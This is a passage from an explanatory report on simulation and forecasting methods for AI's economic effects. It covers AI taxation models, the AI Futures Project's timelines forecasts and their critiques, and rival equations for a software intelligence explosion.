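In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) asks the narrower question of which taxes can reach the profits if a foreign company owns the AI that a country depends on. The model follows 2,000 simulated households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world through 600 periods. Every payment goes from one party to another, so money can't appear from nowhere. The speed of automation is an input, with AI and robots taking over tasks on a fixed schedule.

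The AI owner charges more for the service than it costs to provide. By default, this extra profit is a quarter of the value produced in the part of the economy where AI works alongside cognitive workers, or about 13% of national output. The money leaves the country as a licence fee, and the owner uses it to buy up the country's capital. The table compares possible taxes once the economy has automated.

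| Policy | Tax revenue from business and AI (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Wossnig then varied the uncertain inputs, most of which have ranges based on earlier economic research:

| Input | Central value | Range |
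|---|---|---|
| Extra profit, as a share of the value produced by AI and cognitive workers | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Share of that profit the owner takes home instead of reinvesting | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| How strongly the owner cuts back on AI when taxed | 0.50 | 0.25 to 1.0 |
| How far new kinds of work replace lost ones | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Share of the remaining lost work that becomes unemployment | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
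| Unemployment benefit, as a share of previous pay | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.58 |

A separate test varied the extra profit from 0.10 to 0.40, and the ranking of the taxes stayed the same. Wossnig lists as robust the conclusion that a levy on AI revenue or licence fees reaches the profits, while robot and corporate taxes mostly miss them. Unemployment is the clearest example of a fragile result. It changes by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much lost work is assumed to become unemployment, which is also the input with the weakest evidence.

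Across sixteen repeats with different random draws, the foreign share of capital varied by at most about 0.2 percentage points, which shows only that chance differences between simulated households hardly affect it. The foreign share fell from about 70% to zero when Wossnig raised the portion of profit that the owner takes home from none to all.

Wossnig warns that no range of inputs accounts for the deepest problem. The model's fixed numbers, such as how easily machines replace workers, come from the economy before advanced AI. If automation changes what a firm is and what workers do, the equations that use those numbers may stop applying. GATE has the same weakness because its default for ρ comes from past economy-wide estimates of substitution.

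### What surviving a sweep shows

In a parameter sweep, analysts run a model across a range of values for one or more inputs. A conclusion that holds across the whole range is better supported than one that holds for only part of it, but it matters why it holds. In Wossnig's model, companies deduct the licence fee before they pay corporate tax. Corporate tax therefore raises nothing from the AI owner's profit, whether that profit is 10% or 40% of the value produced, and more runs would not change the result. The sweep confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption about the deduction. Whether a real tax authority would let companies deduct the whole fee is a question of tax law.

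Officials can still use results like this to identify which assumption to check. The results are misleading only when people count the runs as evidence. Wossnig found, for example, that moving the AI company's servers abroad did not change revenue from the levy, and attributes this to how the tax is defined. A later experiment let the owner book some of its profit in another country. Under a package of several taxes, making this easier cut revenue from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output and raised the foreign share of capital from about 34% to 48%. The earlier version had no way to move profits, so varying the location of the servers could not have revealed this effect.

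Sweeps can also mislead when analysts change one input at a time. In the ministry's model from earlier, waiting fails if T = 7d + g is below 36 months. Suppose the analysts start from the middle of both ranges, with doublings of 7 months and a lag of 12. If they vary only the lag, from 0 to 24 months, T stays between 49 and 73 and waiting never fails, so they might conclude that the lag doesn't matter. But if doublings take 4.5 months, waiting fails only if the lag is below 4.5 months.

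The problem gets worse when inputs multiply each other. Unemployment in Wossnig's model depends on how much work disappears without replacement and on how much of that loss becomes unemployment. Setting both inputs high raises unemployment more than the two separate tests suggest. Wossnig tried some combinations and found that unemployment approached half the workforce when no new kinds of work appeared and much of the loss became unemployment. But the main comparison moved each of the six inputs separately, so it included none of their 64 combinations of high and low values.

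Wossnig also varied eight inputs together, in about 1,150 runs, to calculate Sobol indices. These estimate how much of the variation in a result comes from each input, including its interactions with the others. For wealth inequality, the index was about 0.61 for differences in households' investment returns, and 0.05 to 0.06 each for tax avoidance and for moving wealth abroad. A second analysis of the same size gave figures nearer 0.13 for the last two, so the smaller indices are imprecise. More importantly, these runs don't test the ranking of AI taxes, because they used a wealth tax in a simpler version of the model, without the foreign AI owner.

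### Using the models to test policies

A full exploratory analysis with GATE would need policies to compare, such as a cap on the size of training runs, which Erdil and colleagues mention as a possible use of the model. But in the standard version, a cap can never score better than no cap, because the planner already chooses the best available plan for household consumption and a cap only removes options. GATE also doesn't model accidents or criminal use of AI, so it leaves out the benefits a government would want from a cap.

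Analysts would therefore have to add those harms, or measure something else, such as how many years workers have to adjust. They could then vary C₁, ρ, the limits on software and the shape of the true automation curve together, and include curves that level off. They would also need different versions of the equations, for example one in which AI speeds up research across the economy. They could then calculate each policy's regret in every run and apply scenario discovery.

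Analysts using GATE for scenario discovery would also have to check for failed calculations. GATE's software searches for the best plan by repeatedly adjusting 800 numbers, five for each of 160 years, and doesn't always find it. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. Nobody can do that by hand for 10,000 runs. Without an automatic check, analysts might mistake inputs that break the software for conditions in which a policy fails.

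Wossnig's study is closer to a policy analysis because it already compares taxes, but which tax is best depends on the goal. Among the policies tested together, the tax on licence fees does most to limit foreign ownership, while a combination of the robot tax and the AI levy raises the most revenue, at 5.2% of output. Analysts would need to decide how to weigh foreign ownership against revenue, and then vary all the inputs together. They should also include retaliation by the AI owner's government, which Wossnig describes as the main practical obstacle to such taxes but leaves out of the model. A tax that performs best in every run could still be a mistake if it starts a trade war.

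### What a probability forecast would need

A forecaster using GATE would have to specify a probability distribution for every important input and say which inputs tend to move together. GATE's website offers ready-made settings based on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of estimates for the inputs, but these are easy to misread. If three inputs are independent, the chance that all three exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000, so a run that sets all three to that level is far more extreme than a 1-in-20 case.

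The forecaster would also need to assign probabilities to automation levelling off and to rival versions of the equations, then update them on evidence. For example, the forecaster should greatly reduce the weight on combinations of inputs that imply $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, unless they can explain why real investors behave so differently from the model's planner.

The biggest gap in Wossnig's model is the automation schedule, which is an assumption and would itself need a forecast. The extra profit is another gap. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money and that competition from freely available models could eliminate the profit. A forecast of foreign ownership would have to include the chance that this happens, whereas a sweep that starts at 10% assumes that some of the profit survives.

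## The AI Futures Project: simulating when advanced AI arrives

Wossnig's model depends on a schedule for automation that it cannot produce. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts such a schedule, with probabilities for the dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence arrives in 2027. It came with a Monte Carlo simulation of when AI could take over the programming at an AI company. The group replaced that simulation in December 2025 and has updated its forecasts twice since.

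### How the 2025 forecast was made

The forecasters first chose a milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that matches the output of an AI company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times faster, and have 30 copies each. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, estimated its arrival in two ways. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked through the code and explained both. (titotal is the pen name of a blogger who works as a computational physicist.)

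The simpler method extends a trend in the "time horizon" of AI systems, which the research organisation METR measures. An 80% time horizon of one hour means a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The simulation started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would have. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tests.

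They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2.5 and 9 months. They gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and roughly 40% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before. The program added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, then shortened the total because AI would already be speeding up AI research. It repeated this calculation many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs in each run, and recorded the arrival dates.

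The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They then added the time needed to extend AI's time horizon to tasks of about half a month and to close several further gaps, such as learning to handle larger and more complicated software. Their central estimates for these gaps added up to about two years, before accounting for any speed-up from AI. The two methods gave medians in 2027 and 2028.

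AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the median from a simulation can differ from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. Suppose two steps remain, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six months. The median for each is two months, so a single run with median inputs gives four months. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 months, and their median is seven. Adding up best guesses for a long list of steps can therefore underestimate how long the whole process will take.

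### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as the authors' central forecast. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the timeline had matched Kokotajlo's median more closely when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by the time the story came out.

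The mode and the median differ when a distribution is skewed. Here is an invented example for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 14% | 94% |
| After 2050 or never | 6% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, although there is a 75% chance that the milestone arrives later. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The long right tail includes a 20% chance of arrival after 2035. A ministry deciding when its safeguards must be ready would use the last column, because it gives the chance of being late for any date it might choose.

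The tail also explains why a forecaster's median can keep moving later. If 2027 passes without the milestone and there is no other news, the remaining probabilities add up to 75%, so the forecaster divides each by 0.75. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then about 47%, and the median moves from 2029 to 2031. The median was a little under three years away at the start of 2027 and is more than three and a half years away a year later, although the forecaster has not changed their mind. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts could become less certain in this way if AI seemed to be taking longer.

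### A story is less likely than the milestone in it

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team aimed for accuracy but described the scenario as one of many possible futures. They also wrote a more hopeful alternative ending.

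Adding detail makes a story less likely, as the ten-step example in the first section showed. This story has China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of automating coding in 2027 and, if that happens, there is a 30% chance that China has merged its projects on schedule. The chance of both is 7.5%. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project concluded that China had probably not merged its projects, so the story probably can't come true exactly as written. AI could still automate coding in 2027, and someone who rejects the forecast for coding because China did not act on time has confused the forecast with the story.

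The AI Futures Project calls its later scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July, they explained that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Instead, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and their deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The year in the title therefore reflects a policy choice and does not mean that the group pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

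The authors do intend the deal's effects as predictions of what would follow if governments adopted it. They wrote the story partly to test the plan, since a proposal that sounds sensible in a paragraph may prove unworkable once someone has to specify who does what and when. Writing the story is a useful way to find missing steps, but it doesn't show how often the plan would fail, because the story follows one future in which governments carry it out successfully. One reader, Csaba Tóth, commented that the story left out a future in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

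### The curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main objection in 2025 was to the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after about 3.6, and so on. However many doublings we add, the total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts.

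The accelerating curve greatly reduces the importance of the other inputs. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about 16 to reach Lifland's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the thresholds are 45 and 73 months away. On the accelerating curve, they are about 29 and 37 months away (ignoring the program's other adjustments). Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but it delays arrival by only about eight months. A Reddit user showed the effect by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date in the simulation was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

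titotal also found that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure in every run, so the simulation included no uncertainty about one of its most important inputs. They gave few reasons for choosing this curve over other accelerating ones, and METR's 11 data points could not settle the matter. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to those points, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted closely. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months.

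To show how much depends on the choice of curve, titotal drew six, each with an argument behind it, and calculated when they would reach the two thresholds:

| Assumption about the time horizon | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
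| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's longer trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at about 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and gave them no probabilities. They are a small exploratory ensemble, and they led titotal to recommend plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty.

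The simulation had other problems. Applied to past years, its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30% over roughly that period. The published description of the second method showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the simulation.

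Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment under the critique. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, promised to correct several explanations, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They also dropped one argument for accelerating growth, which titotal thought supported the opposite conclusion. Lifland had already released a revised model that treated the 10% figure as uncertain. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

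They did not accept that a forecast should use only what the data can confirm. Lifland conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought some acceleration plausible because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Leaving acceleration out would also be an assumption. This is a fair reason to include such a curve, but a weak reason to give a single version of it 40% of the probability. The critique weakened the exact percentages more than the claim that 2027 was possible, since three of titotal's own six curves reach Jurkovic's threshold by the middle of that year.

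### The replacement model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines the arrival of automated coding and what follows it in one simulation. Its authors built their own model partly because experts disagree so much. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, for example, the median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. The simulation has three stages:

- In the first, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace an AI company's whole programming staff.
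- In the second, AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and can do all the company's AI research.
- In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Milestones here include an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

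The main inputs to the first stage are growth in computing power and research staff, the METR trend, the horizon an automated coder would need, and how much AI already speeds up research. The later stages depend on how quickly research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (The next section examines the equations for AI improving itself.) The forecasters took some inputs from data and guessed the rest.

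With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerated, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two years of the roughly five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on AI research. The old model had wrongly assumed that gains in software efficiency would never get harder to achieve, and it contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the computing power needed for experiments added about another. Revised estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time horizon, added the last year. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

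The new simulation gives a 9% chance of arrival before the old simulation's median date, compared with 50%, by definition, in the old one. Running the old simulation more times would not have revealed the problem, because every run contained the same mistakes.

The new model still depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own model. One of the 33 sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doubling and kept his other inputs unchanged, his predicted date moved five years later, to 2034.

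The forecasters also adjust the model's results by judgement. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He put a 10% chance on the automated coder arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2085 or never. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

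### What changed in 2026

By the spring, Lifland's median had moved to mid-2030, about as large a shift as Kokotajlo's move to mid-2028. AI Futures gives several reasons. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, both forecasters lowered their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

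This shows that the time horizon only weakly constrains the date. Nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

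An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the excess over 1. In a simple version of the method, Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2 and assumes that the excess doubles every five months. He thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

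The weak point is the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other two inputs unchanged, raising today's uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date from spring 2030 to September 2027. Evidence on the growth rate is also thin. Part of the apparent rise in Anthropic's surveys, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, may come from a change in method, because the first figure is a median among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to colleagues.

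A commenter on the update raised the more basic objection that a tool could make programmers a hundred times faster and still produce nothing without them. The forecasters replied that they expect a gradual transition, with AI taking on more of the work until it can do everything. That is plausible, but the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests, and a company cannot dismiss its programmers until AI can do those too.

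The August update added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. Here are some of the inputs and adjustments on which the three differ:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI's research taste improves (model's scale) | 3 | 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Value of a top researcher's experiment, compared with a typical researcher's | 4 times | 4 times | 4.35 times |
| Adjustment to the model's date for the automated coder | one month earlier, with a slightly narrower range | later | lower probability of arrival by 2030 and by 2035 |

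The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. For Kokotajlo, the uplift method gave a median of October 2027, according to figures from the model's website that a reader of the AI Futures Project quoted. The 10th percentile was November 2026, 11 months before the median, and the 90th was May 2031, 43 months after it. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was November 2028, and his most likely year for it had moved from 2027 to 2028.

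The time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projections of computing power. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland, however, saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

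The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents implied that the forecasters were allowing for such delays, but some forecasters were not. A ministry that wants the actual chance has to add its own estimate of the delays. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that regulation or some other shock will push the automated coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% becomes 48%.

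### What a narrow interval leaves out

A forecaster who wants to rely less on judgement could extend the measured trend and estimate the uncertainty from the data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) does this as part of a study of whether companies will build their own software. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of METR's 50% time horizons for leading models released since 2023, which gives a doubling time of about 129 days. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach a month of work (167 hours) around September 2027.

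To put a range on that date, they resampled the models 10,000 times. In the usual form of this technique, called bootstrapping, a computer randomly draws a new list of the same length from the original models, allowing repeats. It fits a new line to each list and records when that line reaches 167 hours. The middle 90% of the dates ran from April 2027 to February 2028.

That ten-month range measures how much the result depends on which models were in the data. Malo and colleagues make clear that it does not cover errors in METR's tasks. If those tasks were easier than real work, so that every true horizon was half the measured one, every resampled line would have the same error. The central date would move about 129 days later, into early 2028, but the width of the range would not change.

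The range also doesn't cover the choices made before the resampling began, and two of them can move the date well outside it. Starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2023 moves the date to November 2028. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves it to September 2028 at the earliest.

A break in the trend is harder to allow for because the data may not show it yet. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to leading models from 2023 and 2024 only, then checked it against the eight that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long, or nearly two doublings. Even if forecasters had resampled the earlier models 10,000 times, every sample would have come from a period of slower growth. If growth slows in the future, forecasts could instead predict horizons that are too long.

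The AI Futures Project's simulations include some of this uncertainty, because the forecasters put distributions on the growth rate and on what the milestone requires. The resulting ranges span years instead of months, which makes them less impressive but more believable, although their widths come largely from the forecasters' judgement.

### Scoring the forecasts

Anyone can score a probability once its deadline passes. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an automated coder exists by January 2030, the model's 70% will score 0.09 and Halstead's adjusted 60% will score 0.16. If it doesn't, the model will score 0.49 and Halstead 0.36. A single result would be weak evidence of which was better calibrated, and a ministry could not wait until 2030 to find out.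 People may also dispute the outcome, because the milestone depends on a company's willingness to dismiss its programmers, which outsiders may not be able to observe.

Forecasters can get earlier feedback by checking smaller predictions along the way, and the story in *AI 2027* contains many of them. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. In August it put the figure at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

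The group considers the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 a success. The story put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months. Its largest numerical error was in predicting AI's prominence in public opinion, which hardly changed in the survey chosen to measure it. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, mainly because of its predictions about China. It also described the story's leading company as secure enough to withstand criminal hackers, and the group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level.

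These scores lend some support to the group's view of the pace of progress, but the forecasters graded their own predictions. They also removed some older predictions between the two rounds, so acceleration may not account for all of the rise from 65%. One of the quantities they scored, how much AI speeds up research, is itself an estimate, and they have since lowered their figure for its starting value. The scenario could also match events closely up to 2026 and still be wrong about 2027, when its AI systems begin to do most of the research.

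## Intelligence-explosion models: when the equations are in dispute

Once AI systems do most AI research, every improvement in AI also improves the researchers. Whether a model predicts that progress will then speed up or slow down depends on which of several rival equations it uses to connect research to results. The question is becoming practical because AI already does some of this research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose 22 authors include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that AI did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

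### A loop that runs on fixed hardware

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that better chips take years to design and build. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson therefore consider what happens if the chips stay the same and AI improves only the software. Their most important number, r, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles once. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research.

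Suppose AI has taken over all the research. Doubling software again requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI workforce does twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before: 6 months, then 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and so on. The total time never exceeds about 55 months, however many doublings there are. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last (6 months, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1), and the total time grows without limit. Software still improves, but ever more slowly. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months.

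The accelerating time-horizon curve that titotal criticised has the same shape, but forecasters chose its 10% shrinkage by judgement, whereas here it follows from r, which researchers can try to measure.

The formula above assumes that doubling the research workforce doubles the rate of progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the GovAI paper's central estimates, which put r at about 1.39 and make each doubling take 0.76 times as long as the last. The formula would give 0.82 for the same r. The GovAI figure is lower because those estimates assume that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. So r is enough to determine whether progress accelerates, but not by how much.

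### Why so much depends on r = 1

Nobody has watched a fully automated laboratory, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (later estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
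| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

An analyst who thinks AI research resembles chess programming would expect progress to fizzle out, while one who relies on the language-model estimate would expect an explosion at almost any value in the estimate's range.

The earlier vision estimate comes from Forethought's own simulation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combined a standard economic model of how ideas get harder to find with a Monte Carlo simulation to forecast how dramatic the explosion would be. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper did not stress enough how crude its estimates were. The reader accepted that crude estimates can be worth sharing when nothing better exists, provided authors make the crudeness clear.

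The probability that r exceeds 1 depends heavily on the distribution an analyst chooses for r. If the analyst treats 0.4 and 3.6 as firm limits and spreads the probability evenly between them, r exceeds 1 in 81% of draws. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so that the stretch from 0.5 to 1 is as likely as the stretch from 1 to 2, the share falls to 58%. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 1.2 with 95% of its probability between those limits, gives 63%. Moving its centre to the chess estimate, with the same spread, gives 37%. These four figures are illustrations, not Forethought's results. The evidence gives little reason to prefer one of these shapes over another.

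Reporting only whether r exceeds 1 also exaggerates small differences. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 64 months at r = 0.98 and about 56 months at r = 1.02. Most governments would prepare for both in the same way, but a simulation that counts explosions includes only the second. Reporting the chance of a thousandfold improvement within, say, four years would be more useful.

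### What happens before infinity

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this accelerating kind to two thousand years of world population. Li and colleagues recall that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population fell far below the curve because people began having smaller families and the old relationship between population and growth stopped holding.

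The software model must fail in a similar way. At r = 1.2, the hundredth doubling would take less than three minutes, too little time to train or test anything. The GovAI paper therefore treats "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where its model breaks down. The model could still be accurate for the first ten or twenty doublings, and that many doublings would be enough to transform the world.

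Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much the infinite result depends on the form of the equation. The usual equation makes the rate of progress proportional to some power of the current level of AI, so any growth that outpaces every exponential must reach infinity by a fixed date. With other equations, such growth can stay finite on every date. This happens, for example, if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they learn a little from one another.

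Ord's more important argument concerns the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build, which he calls the generation time. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, but training a new model can take months. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate steps, it can reach infinity in a finite period only if infinitely many steps fit into that period and their improvements add up without limit. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, progress stays finite on every date, even if each step brings a far larger improvement than the last.

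The table applies this to the earlier example and gives the number of months needed to reach each level. It assumes that each trip around the loop doubles software once.

| Assumption | 1,000 times better | 1 million times better | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, no minimum | 38 | 50 | 55 |
| r = 1.2, at least three months per doubling | 39 | 69 | never |
| r = 0.8 | 148 | 983 | never |

The three-month minimum removes the infinity but barely delays the thousandfold improvement. A ministry preparing for a thousandfold improvement could ignore the dispute about infinity and concentrate on r. If it cared about a millionfold improvement, it would also need to know the minimum.

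Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential when the feedback loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

Li and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different equation, in which each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. Any such delay prevents the model from reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth is still extremely fast, though. With a three-month delay and the GovAI paper's values, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months.

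An infinite result can also come from the choice of measure. Ord points out that METR's time horizon would become infinite if AI were perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests. The same AI could still be poor at learning on the job or at inventing something new.

### Two conditions instead of one

The usual equation adds up all research labour into a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He replaces the single quantity with a set of research tasks that must all get done. He also distinguishes progress in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

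Improving efficiency or capability alone is not enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires the returns to efficiency and to capability to each exceed 1. Unlike Forethought's model, this one never reaches full automation, so the question is only whether the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

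Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, which gives 1.07, just above the threshold. The estimate would be 0.80 if staff grew about 3.2-fold a year, the top of his range, and 1.44 if staff grew about 1.9-fold, the bottom of his range.

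His estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon. Using the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He also uses GATE's value for how well one task substitutes for another. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

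Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, so he says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The results still show that modelling only efficiency or only capability would produce more explosions from the same data, since efficiency passes its test in 56% of draws and capability in 85%.

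The model accounts for the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power needed for experiments or for training new models. A shortage of either could stop an explosion that the model allows.

### Luck and ignorance

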